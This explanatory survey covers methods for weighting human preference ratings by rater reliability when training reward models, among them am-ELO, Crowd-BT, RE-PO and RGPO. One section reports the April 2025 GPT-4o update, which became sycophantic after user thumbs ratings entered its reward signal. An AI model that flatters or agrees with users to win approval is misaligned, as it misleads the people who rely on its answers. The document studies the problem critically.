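The prior's strength should depend on how much users' true accuracies differ. Beta(6,4) implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the prior would count as about 95 ratings, and three correct ratings would raise the estimate only from 60% to 61%. A developer can estimate the spread from users who have several checked ratings.

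Shrinkage prevents absurd weights, but it can't supply missing information. Even three ratings that have been checked and found correct reduce the standard deviation of the estimate only from 15 points to 12. If experts check 1% of ratings on a site where people give fewer than four each, over 95% of users will have no checked ratings and will keep the starting estimate of 60%.

### Weighting by topic and type of answer

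Expert checks are more useful when a developer pools them by topic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 users, ten topics and a budget of 2,000 checks. If the developer spread the checks across individual users, they would reach at most one user in 50, and a single correct rating would raise the estimate of that user's accuracy only from 60% to 64%. Pooling by topic gives 200 checks per topic, enough to estimate users' accuracy on each topic to within about 7 percentage points.

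If users are right 75% of the time about cooking and 55% of the time about medicines, a cooking vote gets a weight of 1.10 and a medical vote a weight of 0.20. These weights can also be used for first-time voters and for data that don't identify voters, such as the Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026).

How much a rating reveals about correctness also depends on the type of answer, which a single weight for each user would miss. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts training data from users' conversations with chatbots, notes that people often react negatively even when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 70% of correct refusals and 80% of mistaken ones. A thumbs-down then multiplies the odds that the refusal was a mistake by only $0.8/0.7$, or about 1.1. If they give a thumbs-down to 5% of accurate factual answers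 and 20% of inaccurate ones, a thumbs-down multiplies the odds of an error by 4.

Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also hard to compare across types of task. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore learn to predict ratings from the type of task rather than the quality of the answer. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing each answer only with others from the same type of task.

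Individual weights may still make sense for very active users. The most active 1% of identifiers in the Arena study cast 22% of the votes on models that hadn't changed, or around 60 votes each. A developer could use the topic's accuracy as the prior and let a user's long record outweigh it. With a medical prior of Beta(5.5,4.5), a nurse who got 18 of 20 checked medical ratings right would have an estimated accuracy of 78%. That record shouldn't affect the weight of the nurse's votes on tax law.

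### What am-ELO measures

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, found a way to estimate something about individual voters even when no two of them judge the same answers. Their method compares voters through the models they judge. It gives each model $i$ a score $R_i$ and each voter $k$ an ability $\theta_k$, and estimates them together. The probability that the voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

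$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number per voter, the voter's ability. If model $i$ leads by 1 point, a voter with an ability of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with an ability of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A voter with an ability of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative ability usually prefers the lower-ranked model.

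The word "ability" is misleading, because the method uses no information about which answers are correct. A high $\theta_k$ means a voter's choices agree closely with the overall ranking, which comes from the votes themselves. Suppose most voters prefer a confident model to a more accurate one, and their votes put the confident model 1 point ahead. An expert who chooses the accurate model 70% of the time would have an ability of $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85, on those comparisons. Liu, Li and colleagues recommend warning or excluding voters with negative abilities and suggest that platforms could reward voters in proportion to their ability, but either policy could penalize this expert for choosing the more accurate model.

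The method also has the label-swapping problem of the Dawid-Skene model, because reversing every model's score and every voter's ability leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers prevent this by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most people vote responsibly. Without that rule, five runs from random starting points apparently produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

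Few users had voted often enough for the researchers to include them. The original dataset contained 33,000 conversations from 13,000 network addresses. After removing everyone with fewer than 50 votes, the researchers were left with 42 voters and 4,321 votes, which is 13% of the data.

Adding abilities slightly improved predictions of how these people would vote. The probability of ranking a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%, with a reported variation of about 0.7 points for each. Predicting votes better also isn't the same as ranking models by accuracy.

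The method did much better at finding bad voters in a simulation. The researchers altered some people's votes by reversing them, turning them into ties or changing them at random. They then flagged everyone with a negative ability, which detected the altered voters with a score of about 90% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. This is good evidence that am-ELO can catch vandals and people who click at random, but not that it can catch people who sincerely vote for false answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method mainly measures consistency with other voters.

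Short records also make differences of taste hard to measure. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that only 115 of 13,383 Arena users had at least 25 votes. They ranked the models for each of these 115 users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 using Elo ratings, and they conclude that individual preferences differ dramatically.

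Some of that difference is probably noise. The users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, which is very little data for ranking up to 20 models. Both methods used the same votes, and people's tastes can't depend on which formula is used to analyze them. With so few votes, Bradley-Terry can give an extreme score to a model that won its only comparison. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, which is a crude form of shrinkage.

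### Users' standards change

The right weight for a rating may change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu selected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so a change in the votes couldn't come from an official upgrade. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. The rise persisted when the researchers compared votes from the same identifier over time, and when they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

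In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked one answer showed no trend. When users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they also judge an answer against a personal standard, so these ratings may drift as the "both are bad" votes did. A developer who combines thumbs ratings from different years could conclude that a model got worse when users had become stricter.

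The researchers removed most of the drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models, which cut the average trend for individual models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The data don't show whether users had become better at noticing errors or had come to expect more, because nobody checked the answers for accuracy. A developer would need new expert checks to find out.

### Arena votes and expert judgment

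User votes can agree closely with expert preferences when users have a good way to test the answers. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people compared programs written by AI models and could see the code run. Two programmers with over five years' experience then judged 470 of the same conversations without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). Running a program reveals many mistakes, but someone asking about a medicine usually has no comparable test.

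An arena can also recruit voters who know the subject. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered votes from a broad, non-expert public inadequate for questions about scientific literature, so they built *SciArena*, where researchers compare the answers. Models answer in plain text, since bold type and bullet points can sway voters. The platform collected over 20,000 votes in its first eight months, and Zhao and colleagues describe the data as high quality. But each vote still records only which answer a researcher preferred, so it doesn't establish whether that answer's claims were correct.

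Expert and general users can rank the same models quite differently. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares Arena's general ranking with one that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. In data from December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 in the general ranking but trailed it by 1440 to 1545 in the expert ranking. Opus's 105-point lead on the expert prompts means that voters would prefer it about 65% of the time.

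This comparison changes both the voters and the questions, so it can't show which caused the difference. Opus might do better on hard prompts even with lay voters. To isolate the effect of expertise, LMArena would need to show the same pairs of answers to both groups. It would also need gold labels to check whether the experts chose the more accurate answers.

Arena already removes some votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists its safeguards, which include detecting malicious users and limiting votes from each network address. In July 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that limiting repeated prompts filtered out around 10% of votes. None of these measures tests whether a voter can recognize a false answer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that a few votes can decide which models rank highest, so a new weighting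 scheme could change the leader without making the ranking more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please or agree with users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It published an explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a more detailed one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

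During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals that score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to the May account, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the user ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

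An example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs make up 30% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, so we can't tell from this case how much damage the thumbs signal did by itself.

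Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

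The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. Its results included thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well when other users rate it. The testers' doubts came from a more independent source, but OpenAI had no figure for them to compare with the favourable user data. Experts could have produced one by reviewing a random sample of highly rated answers and recording how many were misleading or too agreeable.

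These testers were experts in how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but not necessarily in the subjects users asked about, so their warning isn't evidence that subject experts would have caught more factual errors. The case does show that users can give a model good ratings even when people applying a different standard have begun to notice a problem.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try models before release. On user feedback, OpenAI said in the April account that it was changing its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Neither account explained how OpenAI would measure that satisfaction or how much it would count.

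Long-term satisfaction may be a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up, but it doesn't measure accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) chose heart-emoji reactions as a training signal partly because they correlated with whether users kept coming back. But users who never discover that an answer was false may keep coming back too.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious use of ratings. Its models for predicting thumbs-up and continued conversation at first agreed well with the main reward model, as they would if all three were sound. After a failed experiment, the developers decided not to train the chatbot directly on the predictions, and cited ChatGPT's sycophancy as an example of the same problem. They used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. This limits the influence of user ratings, but an answer that flatters the user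 can still rank higher because of them.

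## How do reliability weights enter the training of a reward model?

The Dawid-Skene model needs several votes on the same pair, but most preference data have only one. A reward model can stand in for the missing votes, because it predicts a winner for every pair. A rater whose choices often contradict good predictions is probably unreliable, even if nobody else judged the same pairs. But the reward model learned its predictions from the same raters, so it may share their mistakes.

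### Two ways to add a rater to the Bradley-Terry model

Let $\Delta=r_A-r_B$ be the lead of answer $A$ over answer $B$. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, assumes that rater $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite one otherwise:

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The other common approach multiplies the lead by a factor for each rater, as am-ELO does for Arena voters:

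$$P_k(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$$

The two formulas make different predictions about where a rater's mistakes fall. These are the chances that a rater chooses the better answer:

| Lead | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, $\eta=0.9$ | Scaled, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | over 99% | 90% | 98% |

Under Crowd-BT, the rater still gets about one in ten of the most obvious pairs wrong, which fits someone who misclicks or misreads the instructions. Scaling fits a careful rater with imprecise judgment, because it predicts errors mostly on close pairs and almost none on the most obvious ones. Both formulas can learn from a rater who consistently chooses the worse answer, by assigning them an $\eta$ below 0.5 or a negative $\beta$. Neither can describe a rater who is usually right but consistently wrong about moons,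 because each rater has a single number for all subjects.

The formulas also differ in how they treat a vote that disagrees with the model's prediction. A vote's pull is how strongly it increases the chosen answer's lead, measured by the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that lead. In the plain model, the pull is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. If that probability is 0.05, the pull is 0.95 in the plain model, 0.27 under Crowd-BT and 0.41 under scaling, using the settings in the table. If the probability is 0.001, the pull drops to 0.008 under Crowd-BT but rises to 0.48 under scaling. Under Crowd-BT, a vote therefore has almost no effect when the model gives the chosen answer a very low probability. This is useful against misclicks but harmful when the model has learned a common misconception and the vote is correct.

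*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses a more cautious version called BBQ. It assumes that each rater judges by the Bradley-Terry model with probability $q$ and otherwise tosses a coin. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with $\eta=(1+q)/2$, so $\eta$ can't fall below 0.5. BBQ can therefore reduce a rater's influence to zero but never reverse a vote.

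Most of the datasets have no true ranking to check against, but one set of compressed images includes the original picture, which ought to rank first. With unscreened raters, BBQ ranked the original first, while Crowd-BT and a version of Bradley-Terry that ignores rater quality didn't.

### Small gains on real comparisons

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested both approaches on comparisons that have correct answers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people was older, and the answer key was the people's real ages. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, and the key was standardized reading levels. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order:

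| Method | Age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Scaled (Shejole and colleagues' version) | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gain on ages is about 0.2 percentage points. It may be small partly because the people who collected the data had already used gold pairs with large age gaps to remove bad workers. Weighting also can't help much when most workers misjudge the same face, for instance because the person looks young for their age.

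Weighting helped far more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44% of all workers, the methods that ignore worker reliability lost a lot of accuracy, and the scaled methods held up best. As with am-ELO, success against simulated bad raters is little evidence that a method can handle people who sincerely make the same mistake.

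### How RE-PO weights a label

Both formulas also work with a reward model's scores. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies Crowd-BT's formula to DPO and similar methods, but the same weights would work for a separate reward model.

RE-PO treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. Suppose the model currently gives the reported order of pair $i$ the probability $p_i$, and rater $k$, who supplied the label, has an estimated reliability of $\eta_k$. The E-step calculates the probability that the label is correct:

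$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k+(1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The M-step then trains the model on both possible orders, in proportion to those probabilities, and sets each rater's reliability to the average weight of their $N_k$ labels:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i\left[w_i\ln p_i+(1-w_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],\qquad \eta_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\text{ by }k}w_i$$

Recalculating every reliability after each training step would be slow, so Cao and colleagues update them one batch at a time. A rater's new reliability is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the rater's average weight in the batch. All reliabilities start at 0.9.

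If the model gives the reported order a probability of 0.2, a label from a rater with reliability 0.9 gets a weight of $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 0.69. With a reliability of 0.6, the weight is 0.27. The weight doesn't simply multiply the loss. It is a target for the model's probability, so the label's pull is $w_i-p_i$:

| Model's probability for the reported order | Pull in plain DPO | Weight and pull, reliability 0.9 | Weight and pull, reliability 0.6 |
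|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.97, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32, 0.27 | 0.07, 0.02 |

Cao and colleagues write that a very low weight "flips the optimization direction", but under the formula the direction reverses only when the rater's estimated reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the weight is always higher than $p_i$, so the label still moves the model towards the reported order, however weakly.

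### How a correct label loses its influence

Suppose an expert correctly labels Saturn as the planet with the most moons, but the model has learned from lay votes to give Saturn a probability of 0.05. Even if the expert's reliability is 0.9, the label gets a weight of only 0.32. Its pull on the model is then 0.27 instead of 0.95, so the model misses most of the correction it needs. The low weight also reduces the expert's estimated reliability, which lowers the weight of their next label.

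The earlier example of misleading pairs shows how far this can go. Lay raters were right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of the misleading ones, which made up 30% of the data. Suppose a model trained mostly on their votes gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on ordinary pairs and 0.05 on misleading ones. An expert then labels a random sample without a single mistake. If there are too few expert labels to change the model's predictions, RE-PO's updates settle on these values:

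| | True accuracy | Estimated reliability | Pull of a correct label on a misleading pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Typical lay rater | 72% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

A lay rater who gets a misleading pair right has about three times as much influence on that pair as the expert. The expert looks unreliable because they contradict the model on every misleading pair, while the lay rater usually makes the same mistake as the model.

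Sending the difficult pairs to the expert makes the problem worse. If 60% of the expert's pairs are misleading, the expert's estimated reliability falls to 0.39. On a new pair where the model is undecided, the expert's correct label then has a pull of −0.11, so it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds each rater's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities already match the true preferences. A model that has learned a misconception violates the calibration assumption. The researchers acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high weights to incorrect labels, though they didn't see this in any setting they tried.

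The test of RE-PO's theorem used a small model and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. It simulated less reliable raters by adding noise to copies of the data, and RE-PO's estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities. This is good evidence that the method can measure added noise. A proper test of the lay-rater problem would concentrate the errors on one kind of pair, such as pairs where the false answer is more assertive.

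### What RE-PO gained

The main experiments used two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Besides DPO, Cao and colleagues tried three related methods, IPO, SimPO and CPO, which use different loss functions. They also compared RE-PO with label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain by the same amount. The table gives judged win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, which measure a language model's preferences rather than factual accuracy:

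| Model and method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

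RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight rows, by 3.4 points on average, though label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two. The 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is probably optimistic. It depends on starting the reliabilities at 0.9, and with three other starting values the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. The main experiments used the best-performing settings from these trials.

These datasets don't identify the raters, so RE-PO gave all the labels one shared reliability. Any difference in weight between two labels therefore came from the model's own predictions. The gains show that discounting labels to which the model assigns low probability can help, but they don't show whether the method can tell good raters from bad ones. Cao and colleagues looked at some labels with very low weights and found answers that were off-task or didn't fit the prompt. A capable model can detect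 such problems without knowing who the rater was.

MultiPref provides a better test because it identifies its 227 raters. With a separate reliability for each rater, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B. These gains are about the same size as those from data without rater identities. The experiment didn't include a version with one reliability shared by all raters, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowing who the raters were.

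### RGPO: correct the label, then weight the pair

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers, so reliability can be estimated before training begins, without relying on the assistant's predictions. The paper's method, RGPO, first runs a Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

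RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight based on how far the raters agree. A rater's reliability $q_j$ is the average of the diagonal entries of their confusion matrix. Among the raters who didn't vote for a tie, let $P$ be the share of the total reliability behind the first answer. The agreement score and the final weight are

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde s=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh(s/\lambda)\right)$$

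where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. The score $s$ is 1 if all the raters agree and 0 if the two sides are equal. The weight $\tilde s$ multiplies the DPO loss. With $\lambda=1$ and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4 to 1 vote gets 0.64 and a 3 to 2 vote gets 0.51. Even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

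This weight is higher when raters agree, whether or not they are right. In the moons example, one rater with reliability 0.9 chose Saturn and two with reliability 0.6 chose Jupiter. If the Dawid-Skene step doesn't class the pair as a tie, it corrects the label to Saturn. But the rater who chose Saturn has only 43% of the total reliability, so the pair gets a weight of 0.51. If all three had chosen Jupiter, the wrong label would have received a weight of 0.88. Pairs where a reliable rater overrules the majority are usually among those that count least in training.

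Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with the same training methods using equally weighted votes, on two base models and two datasets. These are the changes in judged win rate, in percentage points. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts from users:

| Dataset, model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B, DPO | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
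| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B, SimPO | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B, IPO | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | +1.4 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | +16.3 | +7.0 | +2.4 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B, IPO | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B, DPO | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B, SimPO | +13.3 | +11.7 | +20.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B, IPO | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
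| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −0.5 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | +8.1 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B, IPO | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.1 |

Thirty-two of the 36 figures are gains, but the researchers report only 15 as statistically significant, and ten of those involve SimPO. The largest gain came where ordinary SimPO had failed on HelpSteer2, cutting Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score reached only 26.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B and HelpSteer2, all three models trained with RGPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the model did before any preference training.

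### Most of RGPO's gain comes from the labels

Huang and colleagues removed each part of RGPO in turn, using DPO and MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights without the Dawid-Skene step | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene step without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The weights did not help by themselves, but they added about a point on each benchmark when combined with the Dawid-Skene step. Their benefit also depended on the tanh formula, since using the agreement score $s$ directly as the weight gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, no better than plain DPO.

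The Dawid-Skene step changes some labels and also discards more data, because it classes more pairs as ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, which cut the training pairs from 9,200 to about 7,400, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of changing labels from the effect of dropping pairs. A simpler filter, which drops the pairs that raters said they were least confident about, reached 45.2% on Arena-Hard, almost as high as the Dawid-Skene step, but only 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

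Dropping contested pairs could also help with factual accuracy. In the lay-rater example with three raters per pair, dropping every pair with a split vote would reduce the share of wrong labels from 25% to about 17%, leaving only the unanimous mistakes.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in the list of annotations as if it were one person, with a single confusion matrix for everyone listed in that position. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the positions differed in their average scores and in the gap between the two answers' scores.

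These differences could mean that the positions carry useful information, as the researchers infer, or they could reflect how someone assembled or sorted the dataset. If different people filled the same position on different pairs, a good rater and a careless one could end up with the same reliability. The gains on HelpSteer2 don't show which explanation is right, because dropping almost a third of the pairs could have produced them.

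### A weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) assigns a reliability to each comparison rather than to each rater. It uses Crowd-BT's formula with $w_i$ in place of $\eta_k$. A penalty keeps $w_i$ at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Unlike in RE-PO, a weight below 0.5 trains the model toward the response the label rejected, because the weight plays the role of a rater's reliability.

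A single vote contains little evidence about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true scores, and thought a vote equally likely to be sound or reversed, would misjudge which it was with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' true scores. That probability is 27% for a difference of 1, 12% for 2 and 2% for 4. At best, a method that uses one vote per pair can therefore find mistakes only on pairs where one answer is fairly clearly better.

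In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the researchers reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 preference labels at random. They compared each trained model with one that DPO had trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good in the eyes of the judge, a separate reward model:

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
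| PLC-DPO, an earlier method | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Weight per comparison | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The new method maintained its win rate as label errors increased, but detecting those errors seems unlikely to have been the main reason. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. It also beat DPO when the researchers hadn't reversed any labels, although some of the original labels may have been wrong. The model's accuracy at predicting the original preferences fell slightly, even as its win rate rose.

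A simulation in the same paper comes closer to the problem of shared errors. The researchers made label reversals depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as an assertive tone can mislead lay raters. They then measured the angle between the direction each method learned and the true one, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.591 for DPO, 0.566 for the new method, and 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. Weighting closed only about 6% of the gap between DPO and the model trained on correct labels, even though the researchers had tuned every method on clean validation data.

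### Reversing raters who are usually wrong

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward model together with a scaling factor between −1 and 1 for each rater. A negative factor reverses that rater's votes. They designed the method for simulated robots, and it works even if no two raters judge the same pair.

As with am-ELO, the votes fit a ranking and its exact reverse equally well. Hosseini and colleagues choose between them by starting every score at zero and every rater at the same factor. The first training step then counts all raters roughly equally, so the majority decides the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who gave reversed answers, the method found the right direction every time. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it never did, and instead reversed the reliable rater's votes.

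Lay raters aren't usually wrong about everything, so a developer is unlikely to see this on a whole dataset. It could happen if the developer fitted a separate model to a subject where most people share a misconception. The method would then mistake the few experts for saboteurs. When raters were wrong only some of the time, the method pushed their factors towards zero or slightly above it, which reduced their influence but didn't identify which of their votes to reverse.

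### Reliability that depends on the subject

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let the scaling factor depend on the question as well as the rater:

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_k(A,B)\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

A nurse might have a factor of 2 on drug doses and 0.3 on tax law, so a single factor for the nurse would be wrong for both. If the better answer scores 1 point higher, the nurse would choose it 88% of the time on drug doses and 57% of the time on tax law.

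The researchers tested the idea on two simulated control tasks with four artificial teachers, each with expertise in a different region of the task. Sending each question to the teacher with the most relevant expertise, rather than to a random teacher, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on one task and from 259 to 890 on the other. The gain on the first task is uncertain because its results varied so much across the five runs.

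The researchers gave the program each rater's expertise, so these gains show what a developer could achieve with that information. For real raters, a developer would have to estimate it, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave to future work. Some questions also fell outside every teacher's expertise, and choosing among the teachers doesn't help with those.

A later method by Czempin and colleagues learns how expertise varies with context. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method uses trusted validation labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

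### Where gold and expert labels come in

Most of these methods estimate reliability without any gold or expert labels:

| Method | What it assigns a reliability to | Can it reverse a vote's pull? | Gold or expert labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | Each rater | Yes | To set starting reliabilities, according to Shejole and colleagues |
| Scaled model (Shejole and colleagues) | Each rater | Yes | None |
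| BBQ | Each rater | No | None |
| RE-PO | Each rater, then each label | Only if the rater's reliability is below 0.5 | None |
| RGPO | Each rater, then each pair | Yes, in the Dawid-Skene step | None used as a standard |
| Weight per comparison (Luo and colleagues) | Each comparison | Yes | Clean labels for tuning in simulations |
| Signed factors (Hosseini and colleagues) | Each rater | Yes | None |
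| Subject-dependent factors (Daniels-Koch and Freedman) | Each rater on each question | Not in the tests | None, but the program knows each teacher's expertise |

MultiPref's raters include subject experts, but RGPO's formulas don't distinguish them from other raters. An expert's votes get more weight only if they agree with the labels that the Dawid-Skene step infers.

A developer who has expert labels could add them to RE-PO by fixing the experts' reliability in advance, but the labels' weight depends heavily on the value chosen. If the model gives a correct expert label a probability of 0.05, the label's weight is 0.26 at a reliability of 0.87 (about what the physicians' disagreements in HealthBench suggested), 0.50 at 0.95, and 0.84 at 0.99. Even an accurate estimate of expert reliability can therefore leave a correct label with little weight, because the formula also counts the model's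 prediction as evidence, and the model learned that prediction from lay votes. Setting the reliability to 1 gives every expert label full weight, including the mistaken ones.

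## Does reweighting make reward models favour accurate answers?

The gains from RE-PO and RGPO are win rates, which measure how often another language model preferred the resulting answers. They don't measure whether a reward model prefers true answers, and some reward models have done badly at that. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, took 88 Korean answers that people had rated highly and had someone insert false information into each one. The changes ranged from a single word to a paragraph. The researchers dropped 34 of the altered answers because reviewers couldn't identify the error, which left 54 pairs that differed only in the inserted falsehood.

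One reward model chose the true version in 43% of the pairs, and another in 39%. Random guessing would score 39% or lower about 7% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the models preferred falsehoods, but neither showed any sign of detecting them. On ordinary Korean pairs, the same two models had picked the better answer about 90% of the time. Both models had learned from English preference data, and the questions drew on Korean culture, so they might do better on more familiar subjects.

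In the same paper, Skywork-Reward-27B, a larger reward model, chose the correct answer to 82% of the easier exam questions in English but only 10% of the 99 harder ones. Choosing at random would score about 50%, so a score of 10% means that something about the wrong answers raised their scores, or that the pairs had a flaw. Son and colleagues suggest that reward models are too small for such questions, but that alone wouldn't explain a score so far below chance.

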